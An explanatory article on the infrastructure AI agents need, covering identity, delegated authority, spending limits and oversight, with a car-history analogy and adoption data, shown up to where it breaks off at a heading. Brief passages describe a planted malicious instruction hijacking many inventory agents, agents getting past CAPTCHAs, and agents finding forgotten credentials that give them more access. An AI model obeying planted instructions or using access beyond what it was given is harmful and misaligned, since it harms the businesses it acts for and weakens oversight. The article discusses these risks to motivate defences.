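# The infrastructure AI agents need: identity, payment, liability, logging and audit, and whether oversight is keeping pace with deployment

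## What complementary infrastructure is, from cars to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act towards a goal without a person approving every step. One agent might compare prices on several websites and place an order; another might find and fix a fault in a company's code. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional software, which needs exact instructions. An agent deals directly with the outside world, including services such as flight-booking sites, and can work from loose instructions. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

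An agent that can do a task well may still be of little use to a business. It needs accounts it is allowed to log into and a means of payment that shops accept, and the person or company it acts for needs some arrangement for when it buys the wrong thing. Economists call these complements, which are things outside a technology that make it more valuable, as roads do for cars. Most complements only add value, but a few are gates, meaning that adoption stalls without them even when the technology is good enough.

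The complementary infrastructure for AI agents falls into two broad kinds. Deployment infrastructure is the shared systems and rules that let an agent take actions such as connecting, logging in, buying and entering contracts. Oversight infrastructure is the shared systems and rules that let people see, check, stop, undo or answer for what an agent does. Some systems do both. The two kinds can grow at different rates, and the history of the car in the United States is a well-documented example.

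### How the car's complements arrived

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 458,000 in 1910, 8.1 million in 1920 and 23.0 million in 1930. Mass ownership came in the 1920s. *Transportation Revolution* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2021), a preliminary paper, reports six cars for every 100 people at the end of 1919 and 19 at the end of 1929. The table below shows the main complements alongside that growth.

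| Complement | Year | Cars registered that year | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline already on sale in ordinary shops | 1900 | 8,000 | Deployment |
| First federal act to share the cost of roads | 1916 | 3.4 million | Deployment |
| Compulsory car registration in the last state | 1921 | 9.2 million | Both |
| First state to make liability insurance compulsory | 1927 | 20.2 million | Oversight |
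| More than 120,000 filling stations | 1929 | 23.1 million | Deployment |
| Driver licence law in the last state | 1954 | 48.5 million | Oversight |
| Driving test in the last state | 1959 | 59.5 million | Oversight |
| Federal law on vehicle safety standards | 1966 | 78.1 million | Oversight |

Fuel was the clearest precondition for cars, and it was on sale before they arrived. Melaina (2007) recounts in *Turn of the century refueling* that the kerosene trade had already built a distribution network that reached country shops, and that people bought gasoline as a cleaning solvent. In 1905 refineries made about 7 million barrels of gasoline, of which cars burned only 600,000. Motorists bought it in cans or from barrels at garages, and from about 1907 they could also buy it from kerbside pumps. Filling stations came later, and their rapid growth began several years after that of cars. There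 were about 15,000 stations in 1920 and 121,513 in 1929.

By contrast, the historian Frederick Lewis Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, listed the spread of garages and filling stations among the causes of the rush to buy cars, along with paved roads and buying on instalments. The two accounts are compatible. Stations may well have drawn in more buyers during the 1920s, but the essential requirement was fuel within reach, and cans and barrels had already met it. The lack of filling stations in 1908 was therefore not the constraint it might have seemed. The improvised methods did have drawbacks. Queues at kerbside pumps caused accidents, and by 1923, 14 major cities had banned new kerbside pumps.

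American roads improved as cars spread, but much more slowly. In 1904 only 7 percent of public road mileage outside towns had any improvement, usually gravel, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916 offered states matching funds and required them to set up highway departments, and a second act in 1921 directed the money towards a connected national system. A contemporary newspaper report, *Mileage of Paved Roads in the United States*, put the surfaced mileage at the end of 1924 at about 468,000. That was three times the improved mileage of 1904, while the number of cars had risen nearly 300-fold. In 1941 about 82 percent of road and street mileage was still unpaved, a category that includes gravel, according to *Public Road and Street Length, 1941* (1997). Good roads therefore did a lot to help cars spread but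 were hardly a precondition. Eli and colleagues point out that better roads increased car sales, and that car owners in turn pressed for more roads, with fuel taxes and registration fees paying for construction.

Those fees help explain why car registration, one form of oversight, arrived early. Every state except Minnesota required it by 1918, and Minnesota followed in 1921. Registration also tied each vehicle to an owner who could answer for it.

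Checks on the driver took much longer. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first licence laws in 1903, but a licence law did not always come with a driving test. In *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), another federal table, 22 of the 48 states had a licence law by the end of 1930 and only 13 had a test. In the other nine, a licence identified the driver but did not show that they could drive. The median state introduced a test five years after its licence law, and Missouri took 49 years. These dates overstate the gap somewhat because a few places tested some drivers earlier. Massachusetts, for example, examined chauffeurs from 1907. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing* confirms that all states have required licences since 1954 and tests since 1959.

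More hopefully, the same table shows that states that started licensing drivers later took less time to add a test. The median gap between requiring a licence and requiring a test was more than 11 years in the 22 states that had licensed drivers by 1930, and two years in the 26 that started later. The most likely reason is that the later states could copy a test that already worked in a neighbouring state.

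Protection for people injured by cars came last. Insurers had sold voluntary policies since the 1890s, but Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory only in 1927, and no other state did so until New York in 1956. In 1966, 58 years after Ford began making the Model T, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. So the complements that helped to sell cars, or paid for themselves, came before or along with mass ownership, while those that mainly protected other people came decades later.

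### The economists' version

Economists attribute such delays to how much else has to change before a general-purpose technology yields its benefits. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularised the term in the 1990s for an invention that finds uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples.

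The best-known illustration is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, once manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In David's account, the missing complement was largely a new way of organising the factory, which manufacturers could not buy from a supplier. Similarly, when an AI agent performs worse than a firm hoped, the cause may be the firm's own procedures.

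### Where the comparison with cars fails

Melaina, who compared early gasoline with hydrogen fuel, warned that his comparisons "hold no predictive power", and the same caution applies to comparing cars with agents. The largest difference is that agents can start work without infrastructure of their own. They can use websites and accounts built for people, often with the principal's own password. Missing deployment infrastructure is therefore less likely to stop agents altogether than to leave them working where nobody can tell them from human customers, which makes oversight harder from the start.

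AI agents can also spread faster than cars did. The number of cars in the United States took 20 years to grow from 8,000 to 8 million, and even at that pace driving tests lagged far behind. Roads need land, labour and public money, while a software company can send a new feature to all its customers at once. Logging tools and spending limits can be distributed as quickly as the agents themselves, provided somebody wants them.

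Whether anyone builds this infrastructure depends largely on incentives. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that governments need not build most agent infrastructure as they build roads, because private firms have good reason to do it. Customers prefer agents that they can control and that work with other services, so Chan expects companies to supply spending permissions, undo functions and communication protocols largely unprompted. He expects companies to do less about harms to the system as a whole. In his example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hijacks all of the agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. The closest parallel in the history of cars is a defect in a popular model, which can affect far more people than one bad driver and which federal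 law did not address until 1966.

Chan's argument suggests that only some oversight will lag. He reasons that the oversight paying customers want should arrive reasonably early, much as car registration did, while the oversight that protects third parties should arrive late. This prediction depends on firms following their incentives, and he grants that they do not always do so.

### Three functions, and a rule for sorting systems

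Chan and his co-authors define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. The definition excludes model training and the memory and computing power an agent needs to run. They compare training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to safety researchers, Chan argues for working on infrastructure as well as training, because training may fail in situations that developers did not foresee and competition may push companies to release agents too early. But an agent used by a fraudster can do harm only through other people and services, which can refuse to deal with it.

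Chan and colleagues sort this infrastructure by three functions.

- **Attribution** ties actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it in case of a legal dispute. Certification backs up claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach, and an agent ID carries this information in one place.
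- **Interaction** covers the ways in which agents deal with others. Examples are separate channels that keep agent traffic apart from human traffic on a website, protocols for communication between agents, devices that hold agents to their commitments, and "oversight layers" through which a user or manager can step in.
- **Response** means detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and through rollbacks that void or undo what an agent did.

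The paper's most practical point for a firm that wants to use an agent soon is that oversight layers and rollbacks help the first firm that installs them. An agent ID is of little use until other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol works only if the other party uses it too. But the paper is a research agenda, and its claim that agents will need such systems as much as the internet needs HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic, rests on analogy. Its catalogue, which the authors call incomplete, has no separate entry for payment or insurance.

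The three functions also cut across the division between deployment and oversight. "Interaction", for example, includes both a protocol that helps agents trade and a control that lets a manager halt them. In most cases, infrastructure is for deployment if it lets an agent act, and for oversight if it lets others see, check, stop or undo the agent's actions. One way to tell is to ask what would happen if the infrastructure were switched off. Without deployment infrastructure the agent could no longer do its work, while without oversight infrastructure it could carry on, but nobody could trace or reverse what it did.

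Some systems pass both tests. A shop might admit only agents that carry an ID, and the same ID might be used to trace a bad order to a responsible person. Such a system counts towards oversight only to the extent that somebody uses it for that purpose. If the shop checks the ID on entry but keeps no record, it has only access control, much as Missouri issued driving licences for half a century without requiring a test.

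### An office that reorders its own supplies

Suppose a firm of 40 people lets an agent reorder office supplies. The agent places about 200 orders a month and may spend at most $500 on each. The firm is both the principal and the deployer, the party that puts the agent to use. The developer is the company that built the agent, and the counterparty is the shop that sells the supplies.

One day the agent tries to buy 120 toner cartridges at $40 each, for $4,800, when it should buy 12, for $480. Whether the shop ships them, how soon anyone notices and who ends up paying all depend on systems outside the agent.

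## How to tell whether a missing complement is really holding agents back

The most visible gap is easy to blame when an agent sits idle, but it may not be the cause. In 1908, people could have made the same mistake by blaming the lack of filling stations for how few people drove. A firm might spend months setting up a way for its agent to make payments when the agent's real weakness is that it misreads the stock list.

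A missing complement is holding agents back only if four conditions all hold: the agent can already do the task, someone wants it done, agents have no tolerable workaround until the complement arrives, and use rises sharply when it does.

| Question | Best evidence | Answer that rules out a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the task? | A trial on the firm's own work that counts failures | No, it fails even when a person supplies what is missing |
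| Does someone want it done? | Money or staff time that already goes on the task | No, few people use the agent even when it is cheap and easy |
| Does use jump when the complement arrives? | A comparison of similar firms with and without it | No, use continues on its earlier trend |
| Can agents work around its absence? | Agents already finishing the task through websites built for people | Yes, and at little cost |

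A firm can often run this test before the complement exists by having a person stand in for it. For example, an employee could type in the card details whenever the agent reaches the checkout. If the orders are still wrong, a payment system will not fix them.

### Can the agent do the task?

The best-known measure of agents' ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance falls to half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

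Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

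An agent may struggle with an order that takes a person an hour, even if it can complete METR tasks of that length. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its human times also reflect people who are new to the work. An office manager may know that one printer takes a different cartridge, which a new hire or an agent wouldn't know.

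The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower starting point.

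Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's real work with METR-style horizons he estimated for the same models from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on how he converted benchmark scores to horizons, but the conversion alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

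Even 80 percent is far too low for purchasing. Out of 200 orders a month, an agent with an 80 percent success rate would get 40 wrong, and one with a 99 percent success rate would still get two wrong. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper co-written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

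A firm's own trial is more useful than any average, partly because failures cluster on certain tasks. METR found that, among tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A firm may similarly find that its agent orders paper without mistakes but gets every toner order wrong. The trial has to be long enough, though, because an agent that fails on 14 percent of orders still has a one-in-20 chance of getting through 20 orders without a mistake. By the same standard, 200 faultless orders rule out failure rates above about 1.5 percent, provided the orders are typical.

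### Demand, jumps in use and workarounds

The time and money people already spend on a task are better evidence of demand than what they say they would like. If each order takes an hour, the office-supply firm spends 200 staff hours a month on reordering and has good reason to want help. A firm that places two orders a month has very little reason to want help, even with better infrastructure.

The most direct sign that a missing complement was holding agents back is a jump in use soon after it arrives. The evidence is stronger when some firms get the complement before others, because a better model released in the same month could produce the same jump. Growing use can also lead to the complement, as it did when car owners pressed for better roads. Few such comparisons have been published for agents so far, so most claims that a particular complement is holding them back rest on the other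 three questions.

Changes in measurement can also look like jumps in adoption. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes had reached about 10 percent by late 2025, then rose to about 18 percent when the Bureau widened the question, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Measuring what agents complete, such as their share of online purchases, is safer than counting firms that say they use AI or shops that could accept an agent's order.

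Workarounds are common because agents can use websites built for people. Chan points out that agents could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, because they can read images. Websites can respond by showing unapproved agents irrelevant content or by scrambling pages in ways people do not notice. He is unsure how long these defences will work, since agents may become harder to mislead. Agents' share of web traffic cannot show whether a missing complement is holding them back either, because a visit may end well before the checkout.

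A missing complement can matter for oversight even when agents can work around it. An agent that borrows an employee's password can place orders, but the firm then cannot tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Other barriers have no technical workaround. If an insurer excludes losses that an AI agent causes, the agent's skill at filling in forms does not restore the cover.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

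However capable an agent is, the steps people still have to do around it limit how much time it saves. Suppose an order takes 60 minutes of human time and the agent can take over 45 of them. A person still spends 15 minutes, so human time falls at most fourfold (60/15), however fast the agent works. If letting the agent pay removes 10 of those 15 minutes, the limit rises to twelvefold (60/5) with no improvement in the model.

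Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work no longer needs a person, human time falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). Here *p* rises from 45/60 to 55/60. The table adds other cases, all with illustrative figures.

| Arrangement | Human minutes per order | Reduction in human time |
|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 60 | none |
| Automatic payment, no agent | 50 | 1.2-fold |
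| Agent orders, a person pays | 15 | 4-fold |
| Agent orders and pays | 5 | 12-fold |
| Agent orders and pays, and a person redoes 1 order in 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| Agent orders and pays, and a person redoes 1 order in 5 | 17 | 3.5-fold |

Automatic payment is a complement to agents in the economists' sense, because it increases output more when a person has an agent. It raises the number of orders a person can handle from 4 an hour to 12 with an agent, but only from 1 to 1.2 without one.

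The ratios can mislead, however. Automating payment saves the same 10 minutes per order in both cases, or about 33 hours a month over 200 orders, while the agent's ordering work saves 150 hours. The twelvefold figure matters most to a business that wants to process many more orders with the same staff. A firm that will always place about 200 orders a month gets most of the benefit before the agent can pay.

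Failures change the result as much as missing complements do. If a person has to redo one order in five from the start, an agent that can pay needs more human time per order (17 minutes) than a faultless agent that cannot (15). The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the failures. Part of what looks like a bottleneck may be unrecognized oversight, since the 10 minutes a person spends paying may be the only time anyone sees that the toner order comes to $4,800. If the firm replaces that accidental check with a deliberate five-minute review, human time per order rises from 5 minutes to 10, and the reduction falls from twelvefold to sixfold.

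### Two views of what sets the pace

There is also a wider dispute about whether complements or abilities matter more for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions and organisations set the pace. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In slides with the same title, Narayanan describes four stages: methods such as language models, products such as AI code editors, early adoption, and adaptation. He stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and argues that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who interviewed him, took the central idea to be that the pace depends on the speed of adoption, which economic, social and infrastructure factors limit.

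*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece by the same two authors, compares their position with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply as AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, gives capability the most weight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They base the forecast on a METR estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI.

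The capability-first view implies that missing infrastructure is a temporary nuisance for agents in ordinary firms, because they will use the same websites, forms and accounts as people once they are capable and reliable enough. On this view, agents are held back today because they still make too many mistakes for anyone to let them use a company card unsupervised.

The disagreement is narrower than the labels make it sound. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that benchmarks do not always reflect practical usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability, and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. It objects to calling AI normal because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is about research inside AI companies, which control their own computers and accounts and need few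 complements from others.

The two views still predict different patterns of adoption. If organisations limit the pace of adoption, use should rise gradually even when models improve abruptly, and firms with access to the same models should differ widely in how much they use them. If model capability limits it, use should be highest in the work models do best and climb quickly as they improve.

### How many businesses use AI

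Official surveys offer the most careful counts, though they mostly measure AI in general, not agents. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes the US survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. Since October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", which US federal documents now use in place of "AI" because of an executive order. The change could affect the answers. Under the earlier wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey period ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

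In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that AI use had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent.

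Other methods produce higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers may not be typical.

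| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | US businesses, September–October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| UK government survey, in Ingham | UK businesses, January–April 2026 | Business reports using AI | 32% |
| FRED Blog | Businesses, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product or service | More than 50% |
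| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |

These shares don't measure how much work AI does. A business could answer yes to the Census question if one employee asked a chatbot to draft an email last week. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

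For an agent, the more useful distinction is between a pilot and production. In a pilot, the agent handles real or test cases while staff remain ready to do the work themselves, and they often check every result. In production, the firm relies on the agent and has stopped doing the task by hand. If the agent could stop tonight without anyone having to take over its work tomorrow, because staff are still doing it by hand, it is in a pilot. Pilots may save no time, since checking is added to the usual work. A disappointing pilot is therefore weak evidence that the agent is incapable. There is also little evidence in a successful pilot that the firm can do without the checks.

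### Why software is ahead

AI has gone furthest in software development. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news outlet Infobae. Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes the model and its engineers know how to use it. The effects in the wider economy are small. Tabarrok notes that in a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their total employment over the previous six months. The information sector, which includes software publishers, was the only one where the figure fell below 92 percent.

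Capability accounts for part of this lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct results. Software teams also had unusually good complements before agents arrived, including automated tests, a record of every change and the means to restore an earlier version. The tests that help developers train a coding agent also help its users catch its mistakes. We would therefore expect software to come first whether capability or missing complements are holding agents back, so its lead isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

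Timing is more revealing. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons would have grown nearly eightfold between early November 2025 and early October 2026. Over the same period, the share of American businesses using AI grew by about two-fifths from 17 percent. The comparison is rough, because a share that starts at 17 percent cannot grow eightfold and firms that already used AI may have begun using it far more. Still, these figures show no sign of business use keeping up with capability, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

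Differences between firms support the same conclusion. In the Census figures that Willison charted, averaged over six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49 employees, which would include the office-supply firm. Large and small firms can buy the same models, so capability cannot explain the difference. A large firm's figure is inflated because it is more likely to have at least one user. But the same effect should make AI use noticeably higher among firms with 20 to 49 employees than among those with one to four, where the figure was almost the same, at 23.3 percent.

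Sector figures don't clearly support either view. In Kent Applied's analysis, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent, slightly ahead of the average, even though health care is heavily regulated and slow-moving institutions should hold it back. In the UK survey, real estate came second among sectors, at 45 percent. This is probably because surveys count any use of AI. A clinic can use AI to write up notes, and an estate agent can use it to describe a flat, long before either would let an AI agent treat a patient or sign a lease.

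On balance, capability seems to determine which work agents do first, while organisations largely determine how quickly that work spreads. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption so far, but it does not show that a missing payment system or login protocol is slowing adoption, because habits, training and a shortage of convincing uses would have the same effect.

### The obstacles firms name

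One way to find out is to ask firms what is holding them back, and they often name data. *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before* (Hale, 2026) reports that British firms see data as an obstacle even as their spending on AI rises. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) covers a survey of 850 executives by Denodo, which sells data-management software. It reports that 67 percent of organisations struggled with data security and access controls for AI.

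Such survey answers are weak evidence that a missing complement is holding agents back. A company that sells a remedy has an interest in finding the problem, and can choose which obstacles to ask about. Respondents may also give a respectable explanation, such as security, rather than admit that they have not found a use for the product. Firms that have never tried an agent can only guess at what would stop them, while heavy users run into more obstacles because they use agents more. Most importantly, an organisation can struggle with a problem and still keep using agents.

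"Data" also covers several different constraints. The office-supply firm's stock list might be wrong, and then even a perfect agent would order the wrong amount. Or the list might be correct but stored in a system the agent isn't permitted to open. The firm would need to keep better records in the first case and arrange access in the second, but an executive could truthfully tick "data" for either.

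The firm would learn more by timing its own orders. For a few weeks, staff could record how long they spend on each order the agent has started, and why. If most of the remaining 15 minutes go on payment, it is worth giving the agent a way to pay. If they go on correcting quantities, letting the current agent pay would only speed up incorrect purchases, and the firm needs better records or a better agent.

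## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

The quickest way to get the supplies agent into the shop's ordering system is for the office manager to give it her own password. But if the agent then bought 120 toner cartridges, the shop's records would show that she had bought them, and she would have little chance of proving otherwise.

A sounder arrangement separately establishes which agent is making a request, whom it acts for, and what it may do. Authentication verifies the agent's identity. Delegation passes limited authority from a principal to the agent. Authorisation determines whether that authority covers a particular action.

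An agent's identity and its authority have to be checked separately. A shop might confirm that a request comes from the firm's supplies agent and still not know whether the firm lets that agent spend $4,800. Or it might accept a key that permits any order without learning who is using it. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that several organisations are working on this gap between identity and authority, including GLEIF, which oversees an international system of company identifiers, and FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys.

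### How people let agents in today

*Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes what people actually do. It draws on public comments and conversations with companies, and gives no figures for how common each practice is.

People often share a password with their agent. NIST objects that accountability depends on verifying both who is acting and what they are permitted to do, and a shared password hides both. It also removes non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that a person cannot plausibly deny an action. An office manager who shared her password could blame the agent for an order she had placed herself, and the shop could not tell whether to believe her. NIST considers this problem most serious in financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

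Developers often instead use a static API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. This is the fastest way to build a prototype, but the key works for anyone who obtains it, usually gives access to the whole service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Other people run the agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. The agent can then open whatever the employee can, and its commands look like the employee's. NIST expects people to keep doing this because it is convenient, and recommends confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can do less damage.

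These habits tend to give agents more access than they need. Firms have long given staff broad permissions too, but agents make the problem worse. NIST warns that an agent can quickly try many routes to its goal and may come across forgotten credentials that give it more access. Asking a person to approve every step is a poor remedy, because people soon approve requests without reading them.

### Setting up the supplies agent

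A firm with a sound set-up keeps a register of its agents. The entry for the supplies agent would give its name, purpose and software, and the person responsible for it. Firms can easily neglect the last item. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies have issued guidance warning of "orphaned agents" that keep their permissions after no one is responsible for them any longer.

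The agent then needs a credential to prove that it is the one in the register. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for issuing such credentials to running software. A program on the firm's systems checks what is running, and on which machine, before issuing a signed document that names the agent. The document soon expires and the system renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent password. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, describes giving each running instance of an agent its own short-lived SPIFFE identity.

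Besides that credential, the agent needs permission to buy things. It gets this through OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a travel app read someone's calendar without learning their password. The office manager logs in to the shop and approves a list of permissions for the agent. The shop's authorisation server then issues a token, a credential that the agent presents with each order to show what it may access. The shop also has to recognise the agent, either by accepting the firm's SPIFFE credential or by registering the agent directly.

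An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works like cash because anyone holding it can spend it. A standard with the name Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to its rightful holder:

1. The agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the authorisation server.
2. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short statement that includes the web address and the time.
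4. The shop checks that the signature matches the fingerprint.

A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the signature. But DPoP gives no protection if an attacker takes control of the agent, because the agent can still sign requests with its private key.

OAuth permissions are traditionally broad labels such as "place orders". An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows a detailed description instead, including amounts and product types. In plain words, the supplies agent's token might contain the following, with illustrative values.

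| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's authorisation server |
| Acting for | The office-supply firm, with the office manager's approval |
| Agent | Supplies agent, instance 7 |
| Accepted by | The shop's ordering system only |
| Permission | Order office supplies, at most $500 an order, for delivery to the firm's address |
| Holder's key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key |
| Valid | 10:00 to 10:10 today |
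| Reference | A unique number for tracing and cancelling the token |

With this token, the order for 120 cartridges at $4,800 would fail if the shop's software enforced the limit. Rich Authorization Requests supplies a format for such limits, but shops and their customers still have to agree on what each entry means. The firm could guard against a shop that ignores the limit by sending every order through its own server to check the amount first.

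An agent can still make an expensive mistake when each order has a limit. After the refusal, it might place ten orders of 12 cartridges at $480 an order, and all ten would pass. At 200 orders a month, a limit of $500 an order allows $100,000 of spending. A monthly limit would help, but a token cannot keep a running total, so a server has to add up the orders as they come in. No spending limit would prevent an order for 12 cartridges that fit the wrong printer.

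### Passing authority on and taking it back

Suppose the supplies agent gets help from a second agent that compares prices. If it handed over its own token and key, the price agent could place orders too. With OAuth token exchange, the supplies agent can send its token to the authorisation server and request a new one that only permits reading prices. The new token can record that the price agent is acting for the firm. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token permits less than the old one, because that depends on the rules the server's owner has set.

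Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, carry the details of an original request through the many services that handle it inside one organisation, so that later services can check what the principal asked for. NIST says the aim is to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.

The firm must also be able to withdraw the agent's authority. If it disables the supplies agent in its own register at 10:02, the shop may keep accepting the current token, and so the agent's orders, until 10:10. The shop can prevent this by checking with its authorisation server before it accepts each order. The firm must also ensure that the shop cancels the agent's permission, or the server might issue a new token at 10:10. SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, can automate part of this.

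The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed comments that companies and other organisations sent to NIST on securing agents and found broad support for unique agent identities, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several of the companies, including Okta, sell identity services and would profit from such requirements, but their advice is largely what security engineers already recommend for people and ordinary software.

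### Comparing the choices

The table compares this set-up with the shortcuts.

| What the agent uses | Whom the shop's records show | What a thief could do with it | How the firm cuts off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's password | The employee | Anything the employee can do, until she changes it | Change the password, which also locks out the employee until she has the new one |
| A static API key | The account that owns the key | Usually anything the service offers, until someone replaces the key | Replace the key in every program that uses it |
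| A delegated bearer token | The employee and usually the app she approved | Whatever the token permits, until it expires | Revoke the token |
| Its own identity and a delegated token bound to its key | The agent, acting for the firm | Very little without the agent's private key | Disable the agent and revoke its tokens |

An agent with its own identity still needs delegated authority. If the firm opens a shop account in the name "supplies agent", the shop can tell the agent's orders from the office manager's, but it has no evidence of who authorised the agent or what limits they set.

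That simple account may still be the most practical choice for a firm of 40 people. A small shop may not accept detailed tokens, and the firm is unlikely to run SPIFFE itself, although the company that hosts its agent might. A separate account with its own password and spending limit would let the firm see which orders the agent placed and cut it off without disturbing anyone else. Moving from a shared password to a separate account is probably a bigger improvement than any later refinement.

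### NIST's project is still at the planning stage

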